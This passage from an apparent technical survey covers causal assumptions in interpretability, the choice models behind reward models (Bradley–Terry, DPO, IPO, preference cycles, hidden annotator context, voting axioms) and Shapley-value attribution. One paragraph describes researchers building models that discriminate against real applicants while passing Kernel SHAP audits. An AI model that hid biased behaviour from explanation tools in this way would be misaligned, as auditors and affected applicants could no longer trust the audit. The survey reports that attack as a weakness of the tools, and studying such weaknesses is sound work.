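Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers adopted the vocabulary of causal inference but not its practice of stating assumptions. Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to say what must be true for their data to support it. Lin and Liu list three such assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

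Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such section, but the checkers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the main text. They want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

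Barez and colleagues set out a detailed protocol for evaluating explanations. For a proposed circuit, they recommend four causal tests:

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the circuit and measure how much the behaviour suffers |
| Sufficiency | Replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains |
| Interchange | Swap the circuit's activations between inputs and check that the output follows |
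| Specificity | Measure the effect on other behaviours |

To test necessity and sufficiency, they recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, much as Ji and colleagues compared their Pythia-1B circuit's signal with random parts of the activations. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrases, and report where the explanation fails. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

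How much the remaining 20–40% matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to make a model less biased can change a circuit and measure the improvement directly, but one who wants to show that a model has no way left to produce a dangerous output needs to account for the rest, including backups that become active only after the main components are gone.

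## Models of human choice behind reward models

Reward models affect how a network is trained. They turn people's comparisons into scores using a formula that psychologists and statisticians developed between 1927 and 1959.

### Three routes to one formula

Thurstone worked in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. A person who repeatedly compares two nearly equal weights will not always call the same one heavier. Thurstone explained this by treating each sensation as a fixed value plus random noise. If option A has the value *a* and option B has the value *b*, a person chooses A whenever

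*a* + noise in A > *b* + noise in B.

Suppose the two noises are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Their difference is normal with variance 2, so the probability of choosing A is

Φ((*a* − *b*)/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Bradley and Terry started from strengths instead of noise. They gave each item a positive strength and assumed that A beats B with probability

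strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

An item of strength 6 therefore beats an item of strength 3 two times out of three. If the strengths are written as *e*^*a* and *e*^*b*, the first item wins with probability σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the logistic function. When the scores *a* and *b* are equal, the first item has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance rises to 73% if its score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

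Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that Thurstone's approach leads to the same formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. This is a skewed distribution in which the noise falls below *x* with probability exp(−*e*^(−*x*)). With *t* = *e*^(−*x*), the calculation takes three steps:

1. B's total falls below *x* with probability exp(−*e*^*b* *t*).
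2. The probability density of A's total at *x* is *e*^*a* *t* exp(−*e*^*a* *t*).
3. Multiplying the two and integrating over all *x* gives the integral of *e*^*a* exp(−(*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)*t*) over *t* from 0 to infinity, which is *e*^*a*/(*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*).

With suitable scaling, the normal and logistic versions never differ by more than about one percentage point.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, people choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Without C, they choose A 67% of the time and B 33%, so the odds of A over B remain 2 to 1. The odds also multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, even if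 nobody has compared A with C.

The axiom also extends the model to full rankings. A person picks a favourite from the whole menu, then a favourite from the rest, and so on, so the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. Researchers call this the Plackett–Luce model, and developers can use it when people rank several answers at once.

### From comparisons to a training loss

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats Bradley–Terry as the standard way to train them. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A network then reads the prompt with each answer and outputs a score *r*. Training lowers the loss

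−log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred answer is 1 ahead, and 1.31 if it is 1 behind.

The original method works best when each item appears in many comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison. That gives *N*/2 comparisons for *N* answers, while estimating *N* separate scores takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. A reward model can work with fewer comparisons because it predicts the score from the text, so it can learn from similar answers and score new ones.

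Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth enough function of known features of the text, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. If the randomness in choices comes from picking an annotator at random, the last assumption means that every answer has a fixed true value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases for two answers must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair.

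Comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site for comparing chatbots, therefore shifts its scores so that they sum to zero. For a reward model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily a better answer than a recipe that scores 1. Comparing answers to different prompts would remove this ambiguity. Sun and colleagues argue that it would also produce more accurate labels, because such answers tend to differ more in quality.

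*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same model of choice without training a separate reward model. In the usual method, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward/τ).

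Solving for the reward gives

reward = τ log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

Subtracting one reward from another cancels the constant, so DPO can insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly. If τ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of the observed preference.

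### A cycle that no scores can represent

Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B and C as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed of voters in the eighteenth century. For example, two out of three annotators might prefer A to B, two might prefer B to C, and two might prefer C to A.

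Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 67% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, because the best fit must match each answer's average win rate, and each answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true percentages, so a developer who looks only at the loss could easily overlook the problem.

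Changing the formula doesn't let a reward model match cyclic majority preferences if it still gives each answer one score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

### Hidden differences between annotators

Pooling people's choices can cause problems even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's income. It proves that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being chosen over another answer. In an election, this is equivalent to giving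 an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

The proof uses the fact that each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the best fit. An answer's predicted win rate is the average of σ(its score − another answer's score) over the other answers. A higher score raises every term in this average, so answers with higher scores must also have higher win rates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The Pell Grant is a US grant for students from low-income families, but most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to everyone else. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But users prefer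 the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.4 lower.

Comparisons record which answer each person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such data to rank answers correctly by their average value to people. Bradley–Terry gets the ranking right if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise, it tends to give strong preferences too little weight. This is bad for the low-income students, but it can also limit the influence of a small group with extreme views.

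Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two annotators instead claim to rank them B, C, A, the total for A falls to 6 and B wins.

Nobody changed their ranking of A relative to B, so the result violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that Arrow required a group's preference between two options to depend only on its members' preferences between those two. Luce's condition requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies Luce's condition by construction, but fitting it to a group's rankings can still violate Arrow's.

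Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
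|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version uses Thurstone's normal distribution, with a separate variance for each answer. When the two halves of the data were combined without marking which half each comparison came from, this version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% and 23% for the separate halves.

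The version in the table instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. "Cautious" means it rates an answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly dislike. Without this caution, it scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases, more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on their scores.

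### Voting axioms

Economists judge voting rules by axioms, much as Shapley did for rules that divide a payoff. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of these axioms to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If a possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model must produce that ranking.

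The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. After the two annotators misreport their rankings, B wins even though three of the five annotators still rank A first.

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fails both axioms if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. It can then override a unanimous preference. For example, suppose answers differ only in detail and warmth, and two groups value these as follows.

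| | One more unit of detail | One more unit of warmth | Two more of detail and one more of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (40% of people) | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Group 2 (60% of people) | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Fitted reward | −0.41 | +0.41 | −0.41 |

If each training pair differs by one unit of a single feature, 40% of people prefer the more detailed answer and 60% prefer the warmer one, so the fitted weights are −0.41 for detail and +0.41 for warmth. Everyone would prefer the answer described in the last column, but the reward model scores it lower. Adding a few direct comparisons of this kind would not fix the error if other comparisons outweighed them.

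The theorem also covers other convex losses, so switching to another common loss doesn't solve the problem. The theorem matters less if the network can change its features during training, as large reward models usually can. With no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry produces the Borda ranking, which respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models fall between fixed features and unrestricted scores.

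Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that can also handle incomplete rankings and cycles. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem. Near-copies of an answer can also distort the ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make it robust to such copies.

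### Near-certain preferences

Small samples can cause another problem, even if people choose exactly as the model assumes. Suppose they choose A over B 80% of the time. If the dataset contains only one comparison of the two, the observed rate will be either 0% or 100%, and fitting it exactly requires an infinite score gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A beats B in every comparison in the data, DPO's optimal policy never produces B. This holds however large τ is, so the penalty that τ controls, which should keep the model close to the reference model, has no effect. A separate reward model gives some protection because developers regularise it and it doesn't fit the data perfectly. DPO loses that protection, although stopping training early can help.

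Part of the cause is that Bradley–Terry measures preferences in log-odds, where an increase from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as one from 50% to 73%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, a method that uses the probability itself. Suppose A always beats B and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The best policy under IPO gives A a probability of 62% if τ is 1 and 99.3% if τ is 0.1, so the penalty still has an effect. The researchers tested IPO only on simple problems with a few possible actions.

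### How well human choices fit the model

People are not very consistent when they judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were less consistent for slight preferences (59%) than for strong ones (74%). This pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which choices are less predictable when the scores are close, but the study's sample was very small.

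Many judgements don't produce a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of the votes in its chatbot comparisons were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Statisticians can extend the model to include ties. But a "both are bad" vote is about the absolute quality of the responses, which the difference between their scores doesn't determine.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a further weakness in Luce's axiom. In a later version of his example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds otherwise identical blue buses, the axiom implies that each option will get a third of the commuters. In reality, the blue buses would take passengers mainly from the red ones.

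A similar problem affects pairs. If blue buses are slightly cheaper than red ones, nearly everyone will choose a blue bus over a red one, even though each may split commuters about evenly with the car. Bradley–Terry wrongly predicts an even split between the buses because each splits evenly with the car. Thurstone's model can avoid this error because it allows the noise in similar options to be correlated. If the noise terms have unit variance and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ) instead of 2, so with a positive correlation, the same small gap in value leads more people to choose the better option.

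*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. In one pairing, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The table shows how many times larger the log-odds were than Bradley–Terry predicts, relative to unrelated models.

| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023–24 | Votes from 2025 |
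|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The 2025 dataset was too small to establish each figure separately, but its combined results differed from the Bradley–Terry prediction. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the 2023–24 votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab testing whether a new version of its model beats the old one.

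Two answers sampled from the same language model are also closely related, so reward models may have the same problem. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores an answer to one prompt, whereas the Arena scores a model across many prompts. In an older set of human preferences between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

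Reward models also make errors of their own. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings per answer, found that reward models often give different scores to answers that people rate about equally. Their scores also matched human ratings less well where annotators disagreed.

### Is the right order enough?

Several of these objections concern predicted probabilities, but Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get those right. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters.

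Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method that developers can implement with standard classification software. An ordinary classifier is trained to predict, from each answer alone, whether it won its comparison, and the classifier's log-odds serve as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and found the classifier to be a workable alternative.

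Their argument applies to picking the best of several samples, but in reinforcement learning with a penalty, the size of the reward gaps also matters. If τ is 1 and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a reward gap of 1 makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. The argument also assumes that there is a correct order to learn. In the college example, the reward model learns the reverse of the order by average benefit. In the example with three annotators, the majority preferences form a cycle, so no order matches them.

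### Alternatives to a single score

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) represents each answer by a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, the log-odds of A over B are the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the annotators' cycle, giving 67% for each of A over B, B over C and C over A. If all the vectors end on a straight line that does not pass through the origin, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

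The vector model needs 100 runs of the network to score 100 answers, while a model that reads two answers at a time needs 4,950 to compare every pair. On data constructed to contain cycles, the vector model was almost always right and Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing. The vector model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark. A successor, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), separates preferences into a part that reflects general quality and a part that can form cycles.

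It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice. When Bakshi and colleagues used a model of this type to predict new Arena votes, it did hardly any better than Bradley–Terry. However, they looked for cycles among chatbots, and cycles could still exist among the answers to a single prompt.

A model that can represent cyclic preferences still doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose training the chatbot towards a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. They first train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then have the chatbot compete against a mixture of its current and original versions.

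For the three annotators, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. It also changes gradually as the share of people with each ranking changes. If 34% of people share the first annotator's ranking and 33% share each of the others, the Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. Bradley–Terry gives A the highest score in this case, so a chatbot that simply maximises reward will always answer A. If the extra 1% shared the second annotator's ranking instead, that chatbot would always answer B.

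Nash learning does not help the low-income students, though. Answers that leave out the grant win 80% of the comparisons, so the equilibrium policy never mentions it. Learning how much the grant matters to these students would require information that comparisons don't contain, such as ratings of how useful each answer was.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with a language model as the judge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later developed a more stable version and used it to train language models.

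### What current reward models use

Bradley–Terry remains standard despite these alternatives. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes the standard recipe as a transformer with the Bradley–Terry loss. The main competitors are generative reward models, which give their verdict as text. *GRAM* (2025), for example, gives a language model both answers and trains it to predict the label of the better one, so the model doesn't have to reduce each answer to a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead proposes a model that predicts a probability distribution over scores and includes Bradley–Terry as a special case.

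Better data may currently bring larger gains than a better model of choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced reward models that outperformed all earlier ones, both Bradley–Terry and generative, on average across seven benchmarks. The developers attribute much of this improvement to a carefully selected set of comparisons. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9, while an earlier Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters averaged 71.0.

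## Shapley values for features and training data

In 1953, Shapley used axioms to identify a single method for calculating in advance what taking part in a game is worth to each player, whereas the axioms applied to linear reward models ruled a method out. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes this value as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

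### Dividing a payoff

Suppose Ann has a bread recipe, and Ben and Cem each own an oven. Ann can earn 60 a day with either of them. A second oven adds nothing, and nobody earns anything without both the recipe and an oven. Each person's Shapley value is their share of the 60, calculated by averaging what their arrival adds across every possible order in which the three could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Ann | Ben | Cem |
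|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cem | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Ann, Cem, Ben | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben, Ann, Cem | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Cem, Ann | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cem, Ann, Ben | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cem, Ben, Ann | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 10 | 10 |

In general, if *v*(*S*) is the payoff of a group *S* and there are *n* players, player *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

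where the sum covers every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the payoff of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
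- **Additivity.** If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

(Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, has three axioms because it merges efficiency with the null player.)

The bakery example shows why no other rule satisfies all the axioms. Its payoffs are the sum of three simpler games. One pays 60 if Ann and Ben are both present, another pays 60 if Ann and Cem are, and the third costs 60 if all three are. In each game, the first three axioms require an equal split among the players who must be present. Additivity then gives Ann 30 + 30 − 20 = 40, and Ben and Cem 30 − 20 = 10 each. Every game can be split into simple games like these, so the same argument applies to all of them.

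### SHAP and the absent feature

If Ann, Ben and Cem run a bakery together, they can find out what Ann and Ben would earn without Cem by having the two of them work alone. A trained model usually needs all its inputs, so it has no output for a customer whose income is known but whose age is not. Someone has to decide what payoff to assign to the incomplete inputs, and Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only once they have.

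Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which treats the input features behind one prediction as the players. They proved that, for a given way of handling absent features, only the Shapley value satisfies three properties similar to Shapley's axioms. They then chose to define the payoff for a group of features as the model's expected output when only those features are known. The features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

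Shapley values are simple to calculate for a linear model with independent features. Suppose the phone company predicts repair times with hours = 1 + 2 × kilometres, and its customers live 1.5 km away on average. For a repair at 2 km, the Shapley value of distance is 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1 hour.

The choice of payoff matters when features are related. Suppose a model's output is *f* = *x*₁, and *x*₂ is always a copy of *x*₁. Both average 0 in the data, and both are 1 in the case being explained. A *conditional* payoff averages over the cases in the data that match the known features, so knowing *x*₂ reveals *x*₁. An *interventional* payoff draws the absent features independently of the known ones, so fixing *x*₂ leaves *x*₁ at its average.

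| Features present | Conditional payoff | Interventional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of *x*₁** | ½ | 1 |
| **Share of *x*₂** | ½ | 0 |

Both columns satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, so the axioms don't determine which is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional payoffs but computed it by assuming that features are independent, which in effect makes the payoffs interventional. Their definition gives each copy half the credit, but their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, gives all of it to *x*₁. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), Lundberg and Lee have since come to favour the interventional version because it has a causal interpretation, and the most common software uses it.

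If a lender's model uses only postcodes, and postcodes reveal race, conditional payoffs give race some of the credit for the model's output. This helps an auditor who is looking for indirect discrimination. Interventional payoffs give race no credit, so they are more useful to a programmer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers state which payoff they used whenever they report Shapley values.

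### Trouble with both payoffs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Interventional payoffs require running the model on impossible inputs. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, changing it alone creates a case that training never covered, and the model's output for that case affects the explanation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that made discriminatory predictions for real applicants but not for the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

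Conditional payoffs avoid impossible inputs, but they require a separate distribution for every group of features, or over a million for 20 features. The shares also depend on what the analyst counts as a feature. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and their values are 10 and 6, so the output is 60. The expected output is zero unless both values are known, so each feature gets 30. If the analyst adds a copy of the second feature, the payoffs match those in the bakery example. The first feature's share rises to 40 and the two copies get 10 each, although no prediction has changed. This split makes sense in the bakery, where a rival with an oven weakens Ben's position, but copying a column of data shouldn't make the information in it less important.

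Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. If the analyst knows that one feature is merely a consequence of another, the redundant feature gets no credit and the other features' shares stay as they were. The method gives up symmetry, and its results depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

Related features also make explanations unstable when developers retrain a model. One training run may rely on *x*₁ and the next on *x*₂, with equally good predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. A ranking that stays the same when the model changes must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking language Lean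 has verified it.

Kumar and colleagues also question what people can do with Shapley values. Take the model *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so *x* gets a Shapley value of 2. Raising *x* further would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might take the positive value to mean that it would raise the score.

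### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that this failure is general. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant with an income of 50 a score of 0.7, and a comparison case with an income of 20 a score of 0.4. Income is the only feature, so its share is the whole difference, 0.3. The share would be the same whether the score rose or fell as income went from 50 to 55, so it doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant.

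The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means the shares add up to the prediction minus the average output on a baseline, such as the training data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

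The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes cases outside the range of feature values in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, there is then a model that has both. Suppose a test uses only the share to decide whether a model is rising or falling. Its worst-case rates of recognising rising models and falling models add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

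This is a worst case over all possible models, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

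How people interpret Shapley values can have serious practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. By their calculation, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the features do.

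Other researchers have narrowed down the cause of the failure. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP succeeds on a class of models exactly when their features don't interact. This result covers SHAP values across many inputs. In the lender's model, the slope can't be seen from a single share, but it would be visible from the shares for incomes of 49, 50 and 51. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

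*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found that even exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Suppose a fire alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat, each of which is present half the time, independently of the other. Now there is smoke but no heat. Smoke alone guarantees the alarm, so the lack of heat is irrelevant, yet it gets a share of −1/8. This is because Shapley values average over the orders in which features can be revealed, and half of those orders reveal the lack of heat before the smoke, when it still makes an alarm less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that an explanation should leave some coalitions of features out of the average, whereas every coalition is acceptable in Shapley's games.

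### Training examples as players

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley in 2019. The players are training examples, and a group's payoff is the performance of a model trained on that group alone, measured on separate validation data. This payoff is less artificial than SHAP's, since a developer can train the model. But exact values require training a model on every subset of the data. A dataset of 20 examples has about a million subsets, and each additional example doubles the number.

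*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the computation. The simplest is to add the examples one at a time in random orders and average what each adds to performance. For *n* examples, this takes on the order of *n*² log *n* training runs, or about 7 million for a thousand examples, ignoring constants. Ghorbani and Zou stopped each order once performance was close to that of the full dataset, which saves computation but biases the scores. The best current estimators use each trained model to update every example's score, and need on the order of *n* log *n* runs, or about 7,000. Other methods replace the network with a simpler model that has an exact formula, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the scores then describe that model rather than the network.

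Training also involves randomness, so repeated estimates can rank the same examples differently. In 2023 Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, as an alternative that is less sensitive to this randomness. It gives every subset of the other examples equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each one was included. The bakery example shows how it relates to the Shapley value and to leave-one-out retraining.

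| Rule | Chance that each other player is present | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 50% | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Shapley | Drawn evenly between 0% and 100% | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Leave-one-out gives Ben and Cem nothing because each can replace the other. It gives duplicated training examples no value for the same reason. The Banzhaf values add up to 75, more than the bakers earn, so the rule violates efficiency. But Wang and Jia proved that, among a broad family of rules that includes all three in the table, the Banzhaf rule tolerates the largest errors in the payoffs before any two examples switch order in the ranking.

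### What the single-run shortcut computes

Even 7,000 training runs are infeasible for a large language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining. The method treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and a group's payoff is how much the validation loss would fall if the step used only that group's gradients. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

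To first order, the payoff of a group is the sum of its members' separate effects. The order of arrival then makes no difference, and the Shapley value of example *z* in a step is simply

learning rate × (gradient of the loss on *z*) · (gradient of the validation loss).

The method adds up these products over the steps that use *z*. Wang and colleagues point out that this sum equals TracIn-Ideal, a score that Garima Pruthi and colleagues defined in 2020 without game theory. A second-order version also accounts for how examples in the same batch interact.

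Every step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so the method never estimates what a model trained on less data would be like. For example, in the short run used earlier to explain MAGIC, a step on the number 4 moves the parameter from 0 to 2, and a step on the number 10 moves it to 6. If the validation example is 8 and the loss is half the squared error, the validation loss falls from 32 to 18 and then to 2.

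| Quantity | Credit for the 4 | Credit for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss if the run omits the example | 2.5 | 16 |
| Data Shapley, by rerunning on every subset | 8.25 | 21.75 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, exact | 14 | 16 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first-order | 16 | 24 |

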